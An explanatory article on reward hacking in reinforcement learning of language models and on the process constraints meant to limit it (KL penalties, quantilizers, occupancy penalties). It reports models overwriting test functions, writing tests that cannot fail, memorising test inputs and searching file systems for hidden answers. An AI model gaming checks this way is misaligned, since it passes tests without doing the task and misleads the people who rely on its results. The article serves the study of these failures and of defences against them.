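# Reward hacking inside training constraints

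## What a training constraint blocks and what it leaves open

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training raises its score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind the score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a number for each one, and changes so that attempts with high numbers become more frequent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from 2016, in which a program in a boat-racing game ignored the track and spun in circles collecting bonus items. Its designers had used the game's rewards as a stand-in for racing well, but the program could earn those rewards by circling.

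Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning run into reward hacking. They can try to repair the score, or they can accept an imperfect score and limit how the model learns, behaves or reasons during training. Such a limit is a process constraint, and its value depends on which behaviours it still allows.

### Training a language model on a reward

A language model is a large mathematical function whose weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next piece of text is. It therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and researchers call this assignment the policy. During training on a reward, the model repeatedly samples answers from those probabilities, and a program, a person or a second model scores them. After each round, a gradient update shifts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and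 low-scoring ones less so.

The score is called the proxy reward, and what the designers want is called the true objective. Designers can rarely compute the true objective. For example, no formula exists for "a program that does what the user needs", so developers run automated tests and reward a pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this substitution as a lossy compression, because many different behaviours get the same score, including some that the designers would reject at a glance. Experimenters measure the true objective with a check that the model cannot game, such as tests it cannot see or change.

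Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable at the next update, and a negative one makes it less probable. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave 0.5 points to code that compiles and 3 more to code that passes every test. Suppose a model writes 16 answers under this reward and all of them compile. If four pass, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. The advantage doesn't depend on how an answer passed, so on a hard problem, where honest attempts mostly fail, a lone answer that passes by cheating gets the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of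 16.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks and a set of tests they could run as they worked. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs instead of a working compiler. The table passes the tests but can't compile a new program. This is reward hacking in the sense that matters for training, because it raises the proxy reward without serving the true objective. An exploit is any one way of doing this.

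Zhao and colleagues also used the definition to measure reward hacking. Their visible tests check features one at a time, while a hidden set combines the same features as a real user would. The visible pass rate represents the proxy reward and the hidden pass rate represents the true objective, so the gap between them measures the hacking. Every frontier agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Weaker models had larger gaps, so some of the gap probably reflects unfinished engineering, which this measure cannot distinguish from deliberate shortcuts.

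The SpecBench agents had already finished training, whereas *Steering RL Training* follows an exploit from its first appearance. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, drawing 16 answers per prompt for 200 update steps. A function called run_tests() checked each answer. The prompt named the function but did not mention that an answer could replace it by defining its own run_tests(). Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, reward hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of answers on the evaluation problems failed the real tests and passed only the model's own test function. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the function. Training without the loophole left the rate at about zero, so a misreading of the prompt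 cannot explain the result.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

A model can learn to exploit a loophole without planning to cheat. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more and more. Because discovery depends on chance, a loophole can also go unused. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more difficulty than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking at all. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. A low hacking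 rate under a constraint is therefore weak evidence that the constraint works, unless the same model hacks on the same problems without it.

### Process constraints and the permitted region

Developers and researchers have proposed several kinds of process constraint:

- a KL penalty, which is a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning;
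- restrictions on the weight updates, which confine training to certain directions of change;
- a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning as well as the final answer;
- rewards for foresight, where an overseer judges how promising an action looks and its later results do not count;
- a monitor that flags suspected reward hacking, combined either with a penalty on flagged answers or with screening, which drops them from training;
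- penalties on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

Each of these constraints leaves a permitted region, which is the set of behaviours or weight changes that the constraint allows or penalises only lightly. The region includes lightly penalised options because many constraints penalise behaviours or weight changes without ruling them out. An exploit that earns three points of reward and incurs a penalty of one still gains two points overall.

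The exploits in *Steering RL Training* show how a constraint can block some exploits and miss closely related ones. For example, a rule could reject any answer whose replacement test function contains no assertion, a statement that halts a program when a check fails. This rule would catch the functions the model wrote that return at once or print values without checking them. It would miss others the model wrote, which assert a few hard-coded cases or assert wrong values chosen to match a faulty solution.

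Other exploits have much less in common. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they act on: surface features such as length or flattery, the reasoning, the judge, or the environment in which the tests run. A rule about answer length does nothing to protect the test files.

### Stopping, delay and displacement

Exploitation stops when the known exploit falls to near zero, no other exploit replaces it, and performance on the true objective holds up until the end of training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, provides an example. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on examples filtered so that it would not start out with a habit of hacking. Hacking then stayed near zero for the entire run, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. The filtering required knowing which examples were hacks, and an ordinary project may not have that information.

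Reward hacking can nearly disappear during training and then return. Wu and Tang gave two small models write access to the code that tested them. During roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but their own solutions failed the new assertions. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly made honest attempts. Test rewriting then came back and dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this course with each of five seeds (the random starting settings of a run). An evaluation at step 20 would have suggested that the hacking had stopped. Wu and Tang had imposed no constraint against hacking in these runs, and the models dropped the first exploit because it earned no reward. The same problem of timing applies to constrained training, because if a run ends while hacking is rare, researchers can't tell from it whether the hacking has stopped or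 is only delayed.

The exploit that came back was also different. Instead of writing assertions, the models now wrote test functions that only printed values and so could not fail. This is an example of displacement, in which a constraint blocks one exploit and training settles on another that the constraint does not catch.

Developers have a similar problem when they maintain training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on a language model, describes software-repair tasks in which leftover build files could reveal the solution. The developers used a separate agent to look for exploits. It found many that they had not seen during training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover. They repeated the process until the agent could find no working exploit in any environment. This is a better point to stop than when no one has reported a problem, though a stronger agent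 might have found more exploits.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models in a hardened environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover it anyway. The attempts escalated from searching the project's history for the official fix, to inspecting the version-control storage, to searching the file system for newer source code or hidden tests. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments that did leak answers. The experiment used finished models, so it shows how many alternative routes a model may already have, but it does not show a constraint redirecting an exploit during training.

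Displacement, where a model switches from the blocked exploit to another, is easy to mistake for success because a detector built for the old exploit shows a low rate in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring performance on the true objective.

### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

Is there any set of policies on which raising the proxy reward can never lower performance on the true objective? Skalse and colleagues put this question formally. They take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under R₁, with later rewards discounted, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under R₂. The pair is hackable on the set if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

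J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the true objective and R₂ the proxy, the pair is hackable when switching from some policy π′ to another policy π in the set raises the return under R₂ but lowers it under R₁. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any increase in it adds at least one point from those rooms, and the owner can lose at most one point in the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

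Two kinds of unhackable reward pair have no practical use. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial on the set of policies, meaning it gives every policy the same value, so there is nothing to optimise. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order, so the designers have already captured the true objective's ranking.

The first theorem states that on any set of policies containing an open set, these are the only unhackable pairs. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. For example, if the cleaning robot can act at random, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic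 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but higher on the true reward, at 1.4. When the robot either always or never cleaned each room, any gain on the proxy was too large for the kitchen to outweigh.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to learned simulations of an environment, explains this geometrically. At each policy, the proxy reward and the true objective each have a direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one quantity and lowers the other, and an open set of policies has room for that change. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions, keeping only policies close to the best one or keeping only policies that nearly always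 take the same action in the same situation, because both sets still have volume.

The second theorem is more encouraging because it guarantees that, for any reward R₁ on a finite set of policies, some second reward is non-trivial, not equivalent to R₁, and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts measure how often, on average, it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted, and its total reward is a weighted sum of them. Without the condition, the theorem fails for a set of two policies with different visit counts. Two points always lie on a line, and any non-trivial reward ranks one policy above the other. Two such rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order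 and hackable if they don't.

The corrected condition guarantees that R₁ can be changed gradually into its exact opposite without all the policies tying at once. The proof follows such a path to the point where the ranking first changes. The reward at that point satisfies the theorem because it ties some policies that R₁ distinguished but does not reverse R₁'s ranking of any pair.

Neither theorem covers language models. There are far more possible contexts than weights, so the policies that one network can represent form a surface with no volume in the space of all policies, though there are still infinitely many of them. For sets like this, Skalse and colleagues give one example that admits a non-trivial unhackable pair and another in which the same construction fails. The geometric argument, however, also applies to weights. Wherever the proxy reward and the true objective slope in different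 directions as functions of the weights that training may change, some small update raises the proxy reward and lowers the true objective.

### From the theorems to a choice of constraint

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. This is the formal case for process constraints. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds a simple result that supports such constraints. A policy's proxy gap is its proxy reward minus its true reward. Removing policies from a set cannot increase the worst case, which is the largest proxy gap in the set.

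But the proof of the second theorem doesn't help a developer choose the set of policies. The theorem shows that, for a given set and a given true objective, a suitable proxy exists. A developer already has a proxy, cannot write down the true objective, and must choose the set.

Guarantees for a particular proxy can also be very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a repaired reward unhackable for just two policies, the best policy under that reward and the reference policy. This means that the best policy cannot beat the reference policy on the repaired reward while doing worse on the true objective. The guarantee does not cover other policies that training might pass through or stop at.

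When neither set contains the other, size alone is a poor guide to the worst-case gap between proxy and true reward. Wahi constructs a case with three equally probable outputs, all with a true reward of zero, where the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of one. One restriction allows the probabilities to move as far as 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another allows only a move to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is roughly a twentieth as far in KL divergence. The tighter restriction has the larger worst-case gap, 0.40 against 0.33, because its only permitted move makes the second output more likely.

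In a second calculation, with five outputs, Wahi compared a bounded family of policies with a flexible one. When the proxy overrated outputs that were rare at the start, the bounded family ended with a true reward of 0.603, while the flexible one overshot and fell to 0.398. When the proxy overrated the most common output, the bounded family's true reward dropped from 0.309 to 0.042. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, with no language model involved, but they are enough to refute the idea that staying close to the starting point is safe no matter how the proxy is wrong.

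*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses economic theory to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves from five axioms, including limited resources and effective optimization, that an optimized agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation does not cover. If a constraint only adds one more item to the evaluation, then under those axioms the agent still puts too little effort into everything that remains unmeasured.

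All these results concern what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking. They call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even when the only policy responsible scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Training on the proxy would almost never find such a policy. Experiments are needed to measure how often training reaches the harmful cases.

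### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives an older argument about what an optimizer does after a designer blocks one of its options. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The best remaining option is cocaine. When they penalise a list of drugs, the AI starts researching a drug that is not on the list. Under broader prohibitions, it turns to a separate machine that administers the heroin, then to paying humans to do it, then to an advertising campaign. After each patch the AI may behave well for a while, until its options widen again.

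When designers add a penalty P meant to exclude a system's best option X, the new best option is generally whatever most resembles X without triggering P. This is displacement, and it often comes with delay.

Yudkowsky states three preconditions. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which the criterion that favoured a forbidden action also favours similar ones. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all those similar actions. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check every other square for a loophole, but nobody can check every possible drug or computer program. Third, the system must lack an exact specification of what its designers value. A chess program doesn't need endless patching because the rules define a win completely. Yudkowsky recommends letting a system act only within categories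 that its designers have positively approved, rather than allowing everything they have not forbidden. A penalty on flagged answers is a list of prohibitions. Keeping a model near its earlier behaviour is closer to a list of approvals, although nobody has examined that behaviour item by item.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed with most of this but doubted that it mattered much. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise something subject to an improvised penalty, because the approach looked doomed. Researchers now run very similar experiments. One intervention in *Steering RL Training* deducts from an answer's test score if a monitor flags it.

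Gradient training differs from the optimizer in Yudkowsky's story, which compares its options and picks the best. GRPO can reinforce only the answers that the model samples. The "nearest" exploit is therefore one that the current policy already produces occasionally. A similar exploit that never appears in a sample earns no reward, however well it would score.

A model may also avoid hacking because its updates reinforce honest solutions instead. When Wu and Tang switched from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, did return. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. A constraint may therefore look effective partly because the problems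 are easy, so a developer who moves on to harder ones has to test it again.

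## Keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy, is a standard process constraint in language-model training. The rationale is that the reward is most reliable on the kind of output the model already produces, because designers wrote or fitted the reward with that output in mind.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

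For a single prompt, write π(x) for the probability that the trained policy gives answer x, and π_ref(x) for the same probability under the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)].

Its unit is the nat. If training makes an answer 2.7 times as likely, that answer contributes one nat, weighted by how often the trained policy gives it. Training then maximises

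E[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the proxy reward, E is the average over the trained policy's answers, and β sets the price of divergence. One policy maximises this exactly:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of reward hacking in image generators, compare two outputs under this policy. Z cancels, which leaves

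π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁) / π_ref(x₂)] · exp((R(x₁) − R(x₂))/β).

The formula does not include the true objective, so if an honest answer and a cheating one are equally likely before training and earn the same proxy reward, they are still equally likely afterwards.

Suppose a model can respond to a programming task in three ways, and β is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability |
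|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 0.89 | 1 | 6.58 | 52.3% |
| Subtle exploit | 0.10 | 2 | 5.46 | 43.4% |
| Blatant exploit | 0.01 | 2 | 0.55 | 4.3% |

The optimum is only 0.42 nats from the reference policy, yet exploitation has risen from 11% to 47.7%. If the developers forbid the blatant exploit completely, its probability passes to the other two behaviours in proportion to their shares, and total exploitation falls only to 45.4%. The two exploits earn the same reward, but the reference policy produces the subtle one ten times as often, and the penalty preserves that ratio. A KL penalty therefore favours exploits that the reference policy already produces often. These are not necessarily subtle, but a reviewer who compares old and new outputs is less likely to notice a behaviour that was common before training.

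As β grows, exploitation at the optimum falls from 87% at β = 0.25 to 25% at β = 1, and then approaches 11%, the rate before training. The example leaves out failed honest attempts. Training would also make these rarer, so a real project would get some benefit to weigh against the exploits.

The formula describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum. A real run may stop well short of that policy or never sample one of the exploits.

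### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

The exploits above each earned one extra point, but some rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty does in that case. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and its results depend on how often the error is extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. It has a light tail if that probability shrinks at least as fast as an exponential, as with a bell curve.

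If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. For example, suppose an output has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of a million. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or roughly 0.02 nats, of divergence and increases the mean reward by about 1,000. Every other output becomes only very slightly rarer, so a reviewer who reads 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

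When the error in the proxy reward has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, a model kept close to the reference policy can still earn unlimited proxy reward while its true value is no better than that policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in mean reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of quality but can be large only for middling outputs. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly selects middling outputs with large positive errors,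 so the true value stays low even though no tail is heavy.

They also measured the tails of the score distributions for two real reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences between answers. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. Across 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also roughly followed a bell curve, but it was unclear whether Starling's did.

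Random sampling rarely reaches an extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. The search found no sign that a policy could earn huge rewards while staying close to the Llama model, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

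In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality falls when training pushes far enough against a learned reward model. This wouldn't happen if the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are most likely not independent, because whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse.

Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward. Wu and Tang's coding reward is already bounded, since no answer can earn more than 3.5 points. Bounding is less suitable where extremes matter. Clipping a trading program's rewards, for example, could penalise a catastrophic loss no more than a large one. Even a bounded reward protects against rare exploits only if β is not too small. For an exploit with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and one extra point of reward, the factor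 exp(1/β) reaches 10¹² when β is about 0.036. Below that, the optimal policy would use the exploit more often than honest work, although training might never sample the exploit.

### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

KL divergence is an average, so a huge change to the probability of one rare output adds little to it. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits how much the probability of each action can increase. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes the procedure. The quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to perform each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

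A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 no action becomes more than ten times as likely. The expected harm that the utility function overlooks is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. Raising the probability of the million-point output from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 would require a q of one in a billion. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

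The bound is useful only when exploits are much rarer than q. In the three-behaviour example, the top half of the reference distribution contains all the exploits, so a quantilizer exploits 22% of the time with q = 0.5 and every time with q = 0.1.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) states the guarantee in terms of rewards. The true reward is the proxy plus an unstated remainder, which lowers the demonstrations' reward by at most k on average. If the proxy never underrates an action, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, there is no guarantee, because the quantilizer may discard the actions that the proxy underrates, and plain imitation has the best worst case.

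Carey tested quantilizers on three games with altered rewards. In Mountain Car, where the goal is to reach the finish line quickly, the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged walking task, it rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball the proxy was the ordinary score, although Carey wanted high scores without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than programs trained to maximise the proxy, which gamed it. But they clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

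MIRI also names repeated decisions as a weakness. If a system quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.5, some sequences of ten actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so computation is not the main obstacle. Developers still have to supply a base distribution whose actions rarely do harm.

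### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

The reference policy of a language model is usually a network that learned to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a network doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small. Keeping the divergence small in this direction ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it may still give some probability to things people never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a 1% chance. A policy that copies the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

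Their main theorem shows how a policy could use this gap in an unfamiliar situation. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates, and more to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever maximises reward. Until the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no past data count against it and the imitator must still give it some weight. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward. The switch adds to the divergence only once, by an amount that depends on how many extra lines of program the hypothesis needs.

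That penalty does not grow with how long the policy continues afterwards. More training data barely raises it either, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues then trained a real model to test whether a small divergence could produce a lasting change. The model played a teacher in a written conversation, and a copy of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and this score was the reward. The researchers built the policy so that its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed a set limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

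With a limit of 20 nats, the trained teacher fell silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point, and empty turns leave room for many more replies. Most of the teacher's divergence came from its first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher changed in the same way but less completely. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to an unhappy student. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

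The experiment tests only part of the theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. But it shows that a model can switch permanently to behaviour no one demonstrated while staying within a limit on divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the system uses the remainder as its probability of asking a human for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, which it does with high probability, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, so the proposal has not been tested experimentally.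 The researchers also warn that it would hold back abilities that people lack.

Replacing KL divergence with a simpler distance can make reward hacking worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, including ones the reference policy never takes, which a finite KL divergence would rule out.

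### Constraining the states a policy reaches

A policy can take nearly the same actions as its reference policy and still lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than its reference at each step can let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare the policies' occupancy measures, which track how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

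Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly than Skalse and colleagues, who compared every pair of policies. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour designers had in mind when they wrote the proxy, or the behaviour that supplied the data for it. In the three-behaviour example, the proxy gives its top score only to exploits. Its correlation with the true objective is negative, so it is not r-correlated even before training begins.

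For an r-correlated proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the reference policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of μ(s,a)²/μ_ref(s,a) over all situations s and actions a, minus one, where μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference policy. The bound holds only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the policy does. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

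Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs far more than KL divergence does. For an output with a reward of one million, raising its probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 adds about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence but about a million to χ². The square root of χ² rises by about 1,000, as much as the mean reward does.

Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and infer the divergence from its output. They tested the method in five environments:

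- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed and the true objective is short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway runs freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy counts the price of insulin and the true reward measures health.
- In a chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one represents the truth.
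- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler from which every plant appears watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
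| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy fell far below its reference. The usual KL penalty prevented this almost everywhere but brought no real gain in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalising occupancy did better in the four environments with many steps. A chatbot that gives a single answer never reaches a later situation, so the two kinds of penalty are the same there, and the only difference is a small advantage for χ². KL divergence gave the best result in one comparison, scoring −10.24 in the pandemic task when applied to situations alone.

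These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A developer without the true reward cannot do that. The theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is above zero.

### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

If designers know only that their proxy has correlation r with the true reward, many different true rewards fit that description. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, train the policy against the worst of them. Their max-min method chooses the policy whose lowest possible return over all r-correlated rewards is highest. The inner problem has an exact solution, which turns the objective into

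r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's mean proxy reward after rescaling the proxy to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. This closely resembles the earlier penalty, but it deducts less for divergence that comes with higher proxy reward. A linear version also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes implausible rewards and reveals which features a policy neglects.

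Liu and colleagues also found that the original occupancy method had trained its second network too little, so the policy still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. They reran the method with more training of that network and got the following true rewards, again with glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Occupancy penalty | Occupancy penalty, better-trained network | Max-min | Linear max-min |
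|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | n/a |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | n/a | 16.32 | n/a |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | n/a |

The max-min method is not clearly better on these true rewards. The original penalty did better in the traffic, chatbot and tomato tasks, though its strength was again chosen with knowledge of the true reward. Max-min did much better on worst-case return, which it was designed to protect. In traffic, its worst-case return was −268, compared with about −51,000 for a comparable run with the occupancy penalty.

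The reference policy's worst-case score is zero, since it has no divergence from itself and an average proxy reward of zero. The max-min policies scored below zero in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. The theory therefore does not guarantee that any of those four policies improved on the reference policy, although all of them did by the true reward. Training also did not reach the objective's maximum in these tasks, since keeping the reference policy unchanged would have scored higher.

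### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The ratio formula gives a rough minimum for β when developers can estimate how often the reference policy uses a known exploit. Let p be that rate, t the highest rate they will tolerate, and Δ the extra reward the exploit earns over everything else. At the optimum, exploitation stays below t if

β ≥ Δ / ln[t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t))].

The test overwriting in *Steering RL Training* started at 0.09% of answers. Keeping it to at most 1% would require a β of at least 0.41 times the extra reward Δ that overwriting earns. The same β would also limit honest work. If the model solves a hard problem in 0.09% of attempts, and a solution earns Δ more than a failure, the optimal policy solves it only about 1% of the time. The penalty's effect depends on reward and prior probability, which may be the same for a rare exploit and a rare discovery.

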